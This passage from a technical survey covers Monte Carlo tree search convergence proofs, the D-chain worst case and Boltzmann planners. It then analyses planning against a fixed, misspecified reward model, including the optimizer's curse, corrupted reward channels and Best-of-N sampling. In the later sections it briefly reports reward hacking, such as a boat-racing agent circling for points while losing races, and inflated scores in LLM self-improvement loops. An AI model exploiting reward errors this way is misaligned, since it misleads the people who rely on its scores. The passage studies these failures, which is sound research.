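The average reward of an action inside a tree changes during the search. For example, a node might have two final actions, one that always gives 1 and one that always gives 0. The node is worth 1, because the planner could choose the better action there. But UCB1 starts by trying each action once, so the node's average after two trials is 0.5. It rises to 0.8 after ten trials and to about 0.99 after a thousand. The planner uses these results as samples of the parent node's action that leads here, and the early ones are too low on average. UCB1's proof requires every new sample to have the same expected value regardless of earlier samples, which is not true here.

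Kocsis and Szepesvári allowed for some drift, but required each action's average to converge and large deviations from the limit to be about as rare as for independent samples. The final decisions in a tree meet these conditions. They then argued by induction that if the actions at one level meet the conditions, so do those at the level above. Their main theorem is that, as the number of trials $n$ grows, the error of the root's average falls like $\ln n/n$ and the probability of choosing the wrong action there falls polynomially.

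Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, pointed out that the induction is faulty because one step relies on a lemma that requires a form of independence, which rewards in a tree do not have. That step probably cannot be repaired, because Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári had shown in 2009 that its conclusion can fail even for a single node with independent rewards. As in the lower bound on simple regret for upper-confidence sampling, the best action can fail in all of its few trials with a probability that shrinks only like a power of $n$. Nearly all the trials then go to the second-best action, and the node's average is too low by almost the whole gap between the two actions. For independent samples, the probability of such a large error would fall exponentially in $n$. A logarithmic bonus is too small to allow for such errors further down the tree.

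### The polynomial bonus

Shah and colleagues start from a weaker condition that does carry over from one level to the next. Suppose that after $s$ trials of an action, its average is too high by $s^{\eta-1}z$ or more with probability at most $\beta/z^{\xi}$ for every $z\ge1$, and likewise too low. The constant $\eta$ is at least ½ and below 1, and a larger $\xi$ means that big errors are rarer. To bring this probability down to $t^{-\alpha}$, set $z=\beta^{1/\xi}t^{\alpha/\xi}$. The bonus is then

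$$\frac{\beta^{1/\xi}\,t^{\alpha/\xi}}{s^{1-\eta}}.$$

With $\eta=\tfrac12$ and $\alpha=\xi/4$, the exploration bonus is proportional to $t^{1/4}/\sqrt s$, where $t$ is the number of visits to the node and $s$ is the number of times the action has been tried. For an action tried 10,000 times at a node with a million visits, $t^{1/4}/\sqrt s$ is 0.32, while UCB1's bonus is 0.05.

With this bonus, the node's own average satisfies a condition of the same form, with $\alpha-1$ in place of $\xi$, so the argument can move up one level. At the root, the theorem gives

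$$\big|\mathbb E[\hat V_n]-V^*\big|\le\gamma^H\varepsilon_0+O(n^{-1/2}).$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of the best plan, $\hat V_n$ is the root's average after $n$ trials, $H$ is the depth of the tree, $\gamma<1$ discounts the reward of each later step, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error in the leaf values. If the leaf values are exact, the estimate converges to $V^*$, though more slowly than Kocsis and Szepesvári had stated. If they are wrong, further trials do not remove the first term.

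The proof supports the form of the bonus better than it supports any constants a practical planner could use. Moving up one level reduces $\alpha$ to a quarter of $\alpha-1$, and the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be above 2 at the top. In a tree of depth 10, $\alpha$ must therefore exceed 611,669 at the bottom, and $\xi$ must be about 2.4 million. Independent rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy the condition for any $\xi$, but Hoeffding's inequality then gives a $\beta^{1/\xi}$ of about 470. With that factor, the bonus at a node on the lowest level stays above 1, the whole range of the rewards, until the node has about 50 billion visits. Until then, the planner tries the node's actions almost equally often.

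The proof also assumes a single best action at each node, and $\beta$ at the higher levels depends on the smallest gap between the best action and the second best. Unlike UCB1, the corrected tree search requires knowledge of this gap to set a bonus that preserves the guarantee. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had already used a polynomial bonus proportional to $\sqrt t/s$. Shah and colleagues note the similarity, but their theorem does not cover that bonus because it applies only to bonuses that fall no faster than $1/\sqrt s$.

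A faster convergence rate does not always make a planner better. *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (Chang, 2024) compares the corrected UCT with UCB1 applied to complete policies, where a policy fixes an action for every state and step. UCB1's error falls like $\ln n/n$, which is faster than $n^{-1/2}$, and Chang concludes that theory does not yet support using UCT. But UCB1 has to try every policy once before its bound applies, and with two actions, ten states and five steps there are $2^{50}$ policies, or about $10^{15}$.

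### Random outcomes

When an action can lead to several situations, the plan has to be a policy rather than a fixed sequence of actions. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) extends the polynomial guarantee to outcomes with fixed probabilities. It splits each decision into a choice by the upper-confidence rule and a random transition. By Hoeffding's inequality, each outcome occurs about as often as its probability implies. The average over outcomes therefore satisfies the kind of condition that Shah and colleagues require, and their argument then covers the choice of action.

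Cömer and colleagues illustrate the result on FrozenLake, a game of crossing a small icy grid. At the square next to the goal, the difference between the best action's true value and its average shrank with more trials and varied less across ten runs. This agrees with the theorem but does not test its rate. Setting the bonus also requires an estimate of the smallest gap.

The extension had precursors. Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud (2013) proved consistency for a variant of UCT that allows arbitrary random transitions and infinitely many actions. Shah, Xie and Xu extended their proof to random transitions in an appendix to the journal version of their paper, *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022). Dam and colleagues object that this appendix uses a high-level reduction and does not include the written-out algorithm.

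Dam and colleagues also change how the planner backs up values. A plain average tends to underestimate a node, as in the example that started at 0.5, while the highest of the actions' averages tends to overestimate it by favouring lucky ones. They use a power mean, which lies between the two:

$$\hat V=\Big(\sum_a\frac{s_a}{t}\,\hat Q_a^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\hat Q_a$ is the estimated value of action $a$. Setting $p=1$ gives the average, and a larger $p$ moves the result towards the maximum. If two actions with estimates of 0.8 and 0.4 have had equally many trials, the average is 0.6 and the power mean with $p=2$ is 0.63. The error at the root still falls like $n^{-1/2}$ for any fixed $p$ that meets the theorem's conditions.

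Later papers apply the same method to other problems. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves polynomial convergence for random transitions and continuous actions. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) proves it for a planner that weighs bad outcomes more heavily than good ones. Its error bound also falls like $n^{-1/2}$, but contains a factor that grows exponentially with the degree of risk aversion.

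### The D-chain

A convergence rate with an unknown constant doesn't determine how long the search will take on a particular tree. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a tree, now known as the D-chain, on which UCT takes extraordinarily long. At each of $D$ steps, the planner can continue along the chain or leave it. Leaving at the first step gives a reward of $1-1/D$, and the reward for leaving falls by $1/D$ at each further step. Only a planner that continues all $D$ times gets the full reward of 1.

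With $D=25$, leaving at the first step gives 0.96, leaving at the second gives 0.92, and leaving at the last gives 0. Continuing therefore looks worse than leaving until the planner reaches the end of the chain. Only the exploration bonus can make the planner continue, and it must do so at every node along the chain within a single trial.

The analysis uses the bonus $\sqrt{\sqrt t/s}$, which is $t^{1/4}/\sqrt s$ again. Let $m_d$ be the number of visits to the node $d$ steps along the chain just before the planner first reaches the end. At that node's parent, the reward average for leaving is at least $1/D$ higher than that for continuing, so the bonus for continuing must be at least $1/D$:

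$$\sqrt{\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_d}}\ge\frac1D,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad m_{d-1}\ge\frac{m_d^2}{D^4}.$$

Once the counts are large enough, each step back towards the root roughly squares the required number of visits.

The original proof began this recursion with two visits near the end of the chain and added up the powers of $D$ incorrectly. Squaring two and dividing by $D^4$ gives far less than one, so the count would shrink instead of growing. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, fix this with a second inequality. The planner continues along the chain only if the bonus for continuing exceeds the bonus for leaving, which means it has left at least as often as it has continued. Each node therefore has at least twice as many visits as the next one along the chain. This doubling raises the count until it is large enough for the squaring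 recursion to make it grow faster.

At depth 25, applying the full inequality level by level shows that the node eight steps from the root needs at least about a billion visits. The node one step closer needs about three trillion, and the root needs more than $2^{1024}$. Orseau and Munos also give a simpler closed formula, but it is much weaker, yielding only $2^{16}$ at this depth. Breadth-first search, which examines the whole tree level by level, takes about $2^{25}$ steps, or 34 million.

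| Rule | Exploration bonus | Depth | Trials before the best plan | Breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCT | $\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$ | 16 | at least $e^{e^{25}}$ | about $2^{16}$ steps |
| Polynomial UCT | $\sqrt{\sqrt t/s}$ | 25 | at least $2^{1024}$ | about $2^{25}$ steps |
| AlphaZero's rule | $2\sqrt t/(s+1)$ | 20 | at least $2^{2048}$ | about $2^{20}$ steps |

UCT does even worse than its polynomial variant because its exploration bonus grows only logarithmically. For UCT, $m_{d-1}$ must be at least $e^{m_d/(2D^2)}$, so each step towards the root adds another exponential, and the bound for depth 16 has more than 30 billion digits.

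AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, adds the following bonus to an action's average value:

$$c_{\text{puct}}\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt t}{s_a+1}.$$

Here $P_a$ is the probability that a trained policy network gives to action $a$, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant. The number in the table is for $c_{\text{puct}} = 4$ and a network that gives each action a probability of ½. The search would be shorter if the network favoured the chain and longer if it favoured leaving.

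The D-chain is a worst case. Orseau and Munos note that these lower bounds don't apply to a planner that never repeats a finished plan in a tree without randomness. The delay also matters little on this tree, because leaving the chain at once earns only 0.04 less than the best plan. But halving every reward except the last would raise that gap to 0.52, and the same argument would still give a double-exponential delay.

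Coquelin and Munos propose three safer rules. The first gives nodes near the root a much larger bonus, which grows exponentially with the remaining depth. Its regret after $n$ trials is at most of order $(1+\sqrt2)^D\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The second, Flat-UCB, calculates confidence bounds only for the leaves and gives each internal node the highest bound among the leaves below it. Its regret bound is proportional to $2^D$ divided by the smallest gap. These two rules reduce the double exponential dependence on depth to a single exponential, but they also explore heavily in trees where a few trials would be enough to identify the better branch.

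The third rule, BAST, requires a bound $\delta$, set in advance, on how much the leaves below a good node can differ. A good node's value then cannot be far above its average plus $\delta$, so the planner can drop a weak branch without trying every leaf in it. The bound doesn't help on the D-chain, where every node on the way to the best plan has both a leaf worth 0 and a leaf worth 1 below it, so $\delta$ must be 1 throughout.

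### Boltzmann search in trees

A planner that picks actions at random in proportion to their Boltzmann weights can reach the end of the chain without waiting for a bonus to grow. Painter and colleagues examine three such planners. The oldest, Maximum Entropy Tree Search (MENTS), combines Boltzmann sampling with a changed objective. It adds to the reward a bonus for randomness, equal to the temperature $\alpha$ times the entropy of the action probabilities. The value of a node is then a "soft" maximum:

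$$V_{\text{soft}}=\alpha\ln\sum_a e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(a)/\alpha}.$$

A node with two actions worth 0 each has a soft value of 0.69 at temperature 1, because the formula rewards having a choice.

With a temperature of 1, MENTS quickly finds the final reward on a chain of length 10, while UCT still recommends leaving at the first step for 0.9. Painter and colleagues then lower the final reward from 1 to 0.5. Leaving at once is now the best plan, since a planner that continues can get at most 0.8. But ten different plans begin by continuing, and together they have a soft value of

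$$\ln\Big(e^{0.5}+\sum_{i=0}^{8}e^{i/10}\Big)\approx2.74,$$

while leaving has a soft value of 0.9. As the search goes on, MENTS therefore settles on the wrong action. Here the simulator's rewards are all correct, but the planner optimises something else.

A low enough temperature restores the right order. Painter and colleagues prove that the simple regret of MENTS falls exponentially if the temperature $\alpha$ is at most $\Delta/(3H\ln K)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference between the values of two actions in the same state, $H$ is the number of steps and $K$ is the number of actions. On the modified chain, this bound is about 0.005. At that temperature, an action whose estimated value is 0.1 lower than another's gets about a billionth of the other's weight, so MENTS explores little beyond the small share of actions it picks uniformly at random.

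Boltzmann Tree Search (BTS) separates exploration from the objective. It also picks actions by their Boltzmann weights, plus a slowly shrinking share of uniform picks, but it backs up ordinary values: each node gets the value of its best action. Decaying Entropy Tree Search (DENTS) adds an entropy bonus to the weights and usually lets it shrink as visits accumulate. The bonus influences which actions the planner tries, but both planners recommend the action with the highest ordinary value. For any fixed temperature, and in DENTS any bounded entropy bonus, Painter and colleagues prove that after $n$ trials

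$$\mathbb E[\text{simple regret}]\le Ce^{-kn}.$$

The constants $C$ and $k$ depend on the tree, and $k$ can be extremely small. The proof relies on the planner taking each action with probability at least $\eta$. The planner therefore follows a particular path of $D$ steps with probability at least $\eta^D$, which may be tiny. The estimates at the end of that path improve only when the planner gets there, and distinguishing two close values takes even more visits.

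On the D-chain of depth 25, a BTS planner with a temperature of 1 continues with a probability of about 0.49 at each node, because the estimated values of the two actions differ by only 0.04. It needs about 55 million trials on average to reach the end, which is far fewer than $2^{1024}$ but slightly more than examining the whole tree would take. At a temperature of 0.01, the Boltzmann weights reduce the probability of continuing to only 1.8% at each step. The theorem holds at both temperatures, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

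Painter and colleagues tested the planners on two grid problems, choosing each planner's settings by a parameter search and running it 25 times. In an 8 by 12 version of Frozen Lake without slipping, the only reward is at the goal, and falling into a hole ends the trial. UCT and BTS receive only zero rewards until a trial happens to reach the goal. The entropy bonus steers DENTS and MENTS away from the holes because no choices remain there, and these two planners performed about equally well. BTS improved more over time than UCT. In a sailing problem on a 6 by 6 grid, where every move carries a penalty and so gives some feedback, BTS and DENTS performed about as well as UCT, while the entropy bonus seemed to hinder MENTS slightly.

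They also held a Go tournament in which every planner used the same neural networks from KataGo, a strong open-source program, and had five seconds per move. Over 100 games, DENTS beat AlphaGo Zero's selection rule 58 to 42, and BTS won by about the same margin. Evenly matched planners would produce a result at least this lopsided in roughly one match in seven, so each match alone is weak evidence. The Boltzmann planners also ran many more trials in the same time, about 5,400 per move for BTS against 1,054 for AlphaGo Zero's rule, partly because they can draw actions from a stored table without recalculating every action's score. The tournament therefore measures speed as well as exploration quality.

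These matches do not directly test the exponential guarantee, because the Go versions of BTS and DENTS backed up average rewards instead of the best action's value. Painter and colleagues made this change because taking the maximum passed on noise from the network's evaluations, and the algorithms played better with averages.

### Simple regret at the root

A planner carries out only the action it chooses at the root, so simple regret matters most there. Deeper nodes are there to supply accurate values to the nodes above. Tolpin and Shimony therefore use one of their two bandit rules at the root and UCT below it. One bandit rule tries the current best action half the time, and the other is the upper-confidence rule with a square root in place of the logarithm.

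Their random test trees show why uniform exploration would be a poor choice below the root when the planner backs up averages. Some nodes in these trees have two actions whose values sum to 1, such as 0.9 and 0.1. Uniform sampling gives each of these nodes an average of about 0.5, however good its better action is, so the averages don't show which node is best. UCT soon concentrates on the better action, and the node's average rises towards that action's value.

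With 16 or 64 actions at the root, one of the two mixed planners had the lowest simple regret in these trees, and their advantage over UCT grew with the number of actions. The square-root version did worse than UCT only when there were few trials. In the sailing problem, the square-root version beat UCT for every bonus size tested, and the half-greedy version beat it for all but a small range of sizes. Both were less sensitive than UCT to the size of the bonus, which matters when there is no time to tune it.

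Uniform exploration can work throughout a tree if the planner separates it from value estimation. Painter and colleagues describe an earlier planner, BRUE (Best Recommendation with Uniform Exploration), that explores in one part of a trial and estimates values in another. Random exploratory choices then do not lower the averages, and BRUE's simple regret also falls exponentially with the number of trials.

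## What search guarantees imply when the reward model is fixed and wrong

In fixed-model search, the average for each plan settles around the reward model's score $\hat r$ instead of the plan's true reward $r^*$. The guarantees for UCB1 and the other exploration rules therefore hold with $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$. UCB1 still has logarithmic regret, measured in lost score. A consistent planner converges to the plan with the highest score, and how much true reward it loses depends on how far the scores are from the true rewards.

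### The transfer inequality

Suppose the reward model errs by at most $\varepsilon$ on every plan. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the exploration rate of the epsilon-greedy rule.) Let $y^*$ be the truly best plan and $\hat y$ the plan that the planner recommends. Adding and subtracting their scores gives

$$r^*(y^*)-r^*(\hat y)=\big[r^*(y^*)-\hat r(y^*)\big]+\big[\hat r(y^*)-\hat r(\hat y)\big]+\big[\hat r(\hat y)-r^*(\hat y)\big].$$

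The first and last brackets are at most $\varepsilon$ each. The middle one is at most the simple regret under the model, because $y^*$ cannot score higher than the highest-scoring plan. It follows that

$$\text{true simple regret}\;\le\;\text{simple regret under the model}+2\varepsilon.$$

More search reduces only the first term on the right, and the planner can still lose the full amount of the second. If two plans worth 0.6 and 0.4 both score 0.5, each score is off by 0.1, but a planner that picks the worse plan loses 0.2, twice the error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the same factor of two for planners that use an approximate model of their environment.

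Applying the inequality to each of $n$ trials adds $2\varepsilon n$ to the bound on cumulative regret, so a logarithmic bound becomes linear. The bound stays logarithmic if the best plan beats every other by more than $2\varepsilon$, because it then also has the highest score. In the earlier example, two game plans win 60% and 50% of their games. If the model's error is at most 0.04 for each plan, the better plan still scores at least 0.02 higher. UCB1 then loses at most about 27,600 wins in a million games, which is 25 times its bound with exact scores. If the errors can reach 0.06, the worse plan may score higher, and UCB1 may lose close to 100,000 wins.

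The inequality can also greatly overestimate the loss. A model that scores every plan 0.3 too high has $\varepsilon=0.3$ but causes no loss, because the errors in the first and last brackets cancel. A Bradley-Terry model's scores have no fixed zero point, so it makes sense to measure $\varepsilon$ after shifting them all by the constant that fits best. Large errors on poor plans are also harmless, as long as those plans still score below the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) identifies the error that can lead to reward hacking as scoring a bad output above the truly best one.

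### Three plans and one bad score

Suppose plans A, B and C have true values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives C a score of 0.9. A greedy planner carries out C and earns 0.1. The largest error is 0.8, so the transfer inequality only limits the loss to 1.6, which is more than the whole range of rewards.

An exploration rule that also chooses which plan to carry out will sometimes avoid C by chance. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the epsilon-greedy rule gets an average value of $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.4=0.13$, where 0.4 is the mean value of the three plans. The Boltzmann rule chooses C 94% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 50% at 0.5.

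The table compares this case with two others. In one, the model is mostly accurate and C is really worth 0.8. In the other, C is worth 0.1 again, but there are 97 more plans, all worth 0 and scored correctly.

| Rule for choosing the plan to carry out | C worth 0.1 | C worth 0.8 | C worth 0.1, plus 97 worthless plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Epsilon-greedy, rate 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
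| Boltzmann, temperature 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Uniform | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.01 |

Randomness helps only if the top-scoring plan is worse than the plans random choice tends to select. With three plans, uniform and epsilon-greedy choice beat greedy choice when C is worth less than 0.55, the average of A and B. If C is worth either 0.1 or 0.8 and the planner cannot tell which, these two rules do better on average only if the chance that C is worth 0.1 is above 36%. Adding 97 worthless plans makes uniform choice worse than greedy choice, even though the model is badly wrong about C. The Boltzmann rule at the lower temperature still gains a little because it rarely picks plans with very low scores.

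Randomness that only affects which plans the planner examines produces none of these gains. After a long enough search, the planner recommends C under any consistent rule. Suppose the model's scores are noisy, perhaps because it scores a different simulated outcome each time, and UCB1 runs for 10,000 trials. UCB1's bound limits A and B together to about 1,290 trials on average, leaving at least about 8,700 for C. The bonus for C is then about 0.05, and after a million trials it is about 0.005. The confidence interval for C narrows around 0.9, although C's true value is 0.1.

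Over the 10,000 trials, UCB1's expected regret under the model is at most 433, but its expected true regret is above 4,300. Choosing plans uniformly would give a true regret of 2,000. UCB1's exploration bonus depends only on trial counts, which contain no information about whether the score is right.

A planner could widen its confidence intervals if it knew how large the bias might be. *Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* (2023) studies a learner that can choose between biased feedback that uses little of its budget and feedback that uses more but is accurate on average. It assumes that the learner knows an upper limit on the bias of each source. Fixed-model search has no accurate source. Adding 0.8 to every bonus in the example to allow for bias would make the intervals valid, but it would raise all three plans' scores equally and leave the choice unchanged.

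### Small average errors

The transfer inequality depends on the reward model's largest error, but developers usually measure its average error. Suppose the base distribution makes 1,000 plans equally likely, and the model is exact on 999 of them but scores the last one 0.8 too high. The average squared error is only 0.00064, and its square root is about 0.025. But a planner that scores all 1,000 plans may well choose the one with the large error. In general, if the average squared error is $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2$, the error on a plan with base probability $p$ can be as large as $\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}/\sqrt p$.

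A cleverer selection rule cannot fully solve this problem. Huang and colleagues compare the planner with another policy $\pi^*$, and measure how well the base distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ covers that policy by

$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

For a policy that always chooses one particular plan, $C$ is simply 1 divided by that plan's base probability. They prove that for every selection procedure and every permitted level of coverage from 16 upwards, some combination of true reward, reward model and comparison policy makes the regret at least

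$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon_{\text{RM}}^2}.$$

With 1,000 equally likely plans and the average error above, this minimum is 0.2. It holds however many plans the procedure samples, because it comes from the reward model.

A misspecified model can have this problem even with unlimited training data, as Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show with a simple example. A decision-maker chooses a number $t$ between 0 and 1. The true reward rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to $t_0$, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at $t=1$. The model can only represent lines of the form $\beta t$. With unlimited data spread evenly over all values of $t$, least squares gives

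$$\hat\beta=\frac{1+t_0}{2},\qquad \text{mean squared error}=\frac{(1-t_0)(3+t_0)}{12}.$$

For $t_0=0.99$, the slope is 0.995 and the mean squared error is about 0.0033. The model is almost exact for 99% of choices, but it always recommends $t=1$, where it predicts 0.995 and the true reward is 0. The best choice, $t=0.99$, would have earned 1. Moving $t_0$ closer to 1 makes the mean squared error arbitrarily small, but the planner still loses the entire reward. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden drop may be unlikely in practice, but they needed it because the example has only one dimension. With many input features, they argue, a model has much more room to be wrong in places that the data rarely cover.

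The reward model's average error limits the loss if the planner stays close to the base distribution. Moving away from that distribution multiplies the average squared error by at most $M$, the largest ratio of the planner's probability of choosing a plan to the base distribution's probability of choosing it, as in the bound by Amortila and colleagues. With 1,000 equally likely plans, a planner that always chooses the same plan has $M=1{,}000$, and its typical error can be as high as 0.8. A planner that chooses evenly among 100 of those plans has $M=10$, so its typical error is at most 0.08. Quantilization, which chooses at random among the top-scoring plans, relies on this trade-off.

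### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate is worth less than its estimate on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. A reward model with no systematic bias can therefore still overestimate the chosen plan. Suppose three plans are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, but the chosen plan is worth 0.

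The upward bias follows from the fact that the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best plan. If $X_i$ is an unbiased estimate of $\mu_i$ and the planner chooses plan $J$, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\max_i X_i\big]\;\ge\;\max_i\mu_i\;\ge\;\mathbb E[\mu_J].$$

The bias grows with the number of plans. If the plans are equally good, the highest of ten such estimates is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, the highest of 100 by 2.51, and the highest of 1,000 by 3.24.

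The upward bias in the chosen plan's estimate shrinks when the plans clearly differ in quality. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures for three plans after finding an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen plan's estimate is 0.54 too high on average, not 0.22 as first published, and the planner picks the best plan 73% of the time. When they are two standard deviations apart, the bias is 0.21 and the planner picks the best plan 92% of the time.

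The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse is an overoptimistic forecast, and that the decision itself can still be the best one given the available information. Similarly, *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that regret depends only on which option the decision-maker selects, not on how accurately they predict its value. If all estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the plans, the plan with the highest estimate is the best choice.

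Unequal noise can make that plan the wrong choice. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull noisier estimates more strongly towards what was plausible beforehand. Suppose plans typically have values around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Plan D has an estimate of 1.5 with a noise level of 2, and plan E has an estimate of 1 with a noise level of 0.5. The adjusted estimates are

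$$\frac{1.5}{1+2^2}=0.3\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{1+0.5^2}=0.8,$$

so E is the better choice. This correction removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the noise levels are right. It offers no protection against an error like C's score of 0.9 if the planner believes that this score is precise.

Rescoring a plan does not help when the model itself is wrong, and a second model may not help either. In the example by Bastani and colleagues, another straight-line model trained on fresh data has the same slope, so it makes the same false forecast for $t=1$. They also show that a well-specified model can produce false gains if its training uses a common safeguard against overfitting, which is to pull predictions towards zero where data are scarce.

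Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities to increase employment, using data constructed so that no policy could do better than random assignment. A standard method, which evaluates assignments with a predictive model, still reported gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee data, obtained with similar methods, range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method could have produced these estimates without any real effect, though it does not prove that the published gains are false. Where past decisions were random with known probabilities, they recommend evaluating the new policy on held-out cases in which its choice matches the one actually made. This uses true outcomes, so it is unbiased even when the predictive model is wrong.

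The winner's curse also affects language models that improve their own instructions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models repeatedly write four new versions of their instructions and keep the best one if it scored higher than the current version. They scored each version by its accuracy on a fixed set of questions and measured the real improvement on 600 separate questions. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the final score exceeded the accuracy on the separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. When it had 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

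Reducing the inflation did not always improve the instructions. A larger selection set increased the real gains on a question-classification task but not on grade-school mathematics, and none of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested reliably beat the simple one over whole runs. Testing the first and last versions on 64 questions the loop had never used for selection made the reported gain unbiased on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The error here comes from using too few questions, so adding more reduces it, but more questions would not correct a scoring rule that measures the wrong thing.

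### Worst-case limits

A wrong reward model can be harmless, depending on which policies the planner can choose. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems by Skalse and colleagues about pairs of reward functions that never conflict, meaning that no change of policy raises the expected reward under one while lowering it under the other. If the set of policies is finite, then under a mild condition every true reward function has a non-trivial proxy that never conflicts with it but ranks the policies differently, for example by treating some as tied. If the set contains a continuous region of policies, any two non-trivial reward functions that never conflict must rank all the policies identically.

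Randomised policies show why a continuous range is more demanding. Suppose the model now scores C at 0.2 instead of 0.9, with A and B still correct. It then ranks the three plans correctly. But a policy that chooses A 78% of the time and C otherwise has an expected score of 0.512, compared with 0.5 for B, while its expected true reward is only 0.49. A planner that replaces B with this mixture raises its expected score but lowers its expected true reward. The theorem concerns all such changes, so it still allows a wrong model and the true reward to agree on the best plan, as they do here.

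If nothing connects the scores to the true reward, no planner can do well in every case. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe a possibly corrupted reward in each state. The same state always gives the same observed reward, so the agent is in a similar position to a planner with a fixed reward model. The paper proves that if every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

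The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror world in which every true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$ and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 for plans A, B and C are compatible with true values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, but also with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The planner sees the same scores in both worlds, so a rule that earns $x$ on average in the first earns $1-x$ in the second. Its regrets are

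$$0.6-x\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.9-(1-x)=x-0.1,$$

which always add up to 0.5. At least one of them is therefore 0.25 or more, half the largest regret possible in either world. More exploration cannot change this, because both worlds would produce identical observations.

This result would not hold if the error in every state had an upper limit, because the transfer inequality would then apply. Everitt and colleagues reject that assumption because their examples violate it. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. They instead assume that only a limited number of states are corrupt. Under that assumption, even with many good states and free movement between them, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose almost all the reward available. A Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence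 of the true one can lose as much, because it cannot learn which states are corrupt and the state that looks best to it may be one of them.

Everitt and colleagues also tested common exploration rules on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, one to four goal squares were worth 0.9, and the empty squares were worth 0.1. With one goal, an epsilon-greedy learner averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of less than 0.01 after a million steps. A Boltzmann learner averaged an observed reward of 0.67 and a true reward of 0.03. Picking squares at random would have given an average true reward of 0.13. With four goals, the Boltzmann learner's true reward rose to 0.11, while the epsilon-greedy learner's stayed below 0.01. Both learners made some random moves but kept returning to the corrupt square.

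Independent checks solve the problem under stronger assumptions. Suppose the agent can also observe a state's reward from other states, and at most $q$ of these viewpoints are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state either from a viewpoint known to be safe or from more than $2q$ viewpoints. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer, so three viewpoints are enough if at most one is corrupt. The agent's average regret per step then falls to zero. For a planner, several reward models could serve as viewpoints only if most of them scored each plan correctly. Models of the same misspecified class, trained on similar data, would tend to make the same mistakes, so the majority score would be wrong.

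## Bounds for keeping the highest-scored of N sampled plans

Best-of-N makes a greedy choice from a random sample, and its only setting is the sample size N. A larger N makes the sample more likely to contain a good plan, but also more likely to contain a plan that the reward model badly overrates.

Suppose one draw in 1,000 is a worthless plan with the highest score, and one in ten is a good plan, worth 1, that scores just below it. All other plans are worthless and have the same low score. Best-of-N chooses the overrated plan whenever it appears in the sample, which happens with probability $1-0.999^N$. It returns a good plan with probability $0.999^N-0.899^N$.

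| N | Chance of returning the overrated plan | Chance of returning a good plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 65% |
| 44 | 4% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.7% |

The best sample size in this example is 44, because smaller samples too often contain no good plan and larger ones too often include the overrated plan.

Even with a perfect reward model, sampling more plans has diminishing returns. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if the true rewards of sampled plans follow a normal distribution, the best of N plans is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Increasing N from 10 to 1,000 only about doubles this gain.

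### The sample-and-evaluate framework

Huang and colleagues analyse Best-of-N in what they call the sample-and-evaluate framework. The planner draws plans from the base distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and learns each plan's score and its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but has no other access to the base distribution or the reward model. They measure computation by the number of draws. Best-of-N and rejection sampling fit this framework, but tree search doesn't because it uses the scores of partial plans to decide what to draw next.

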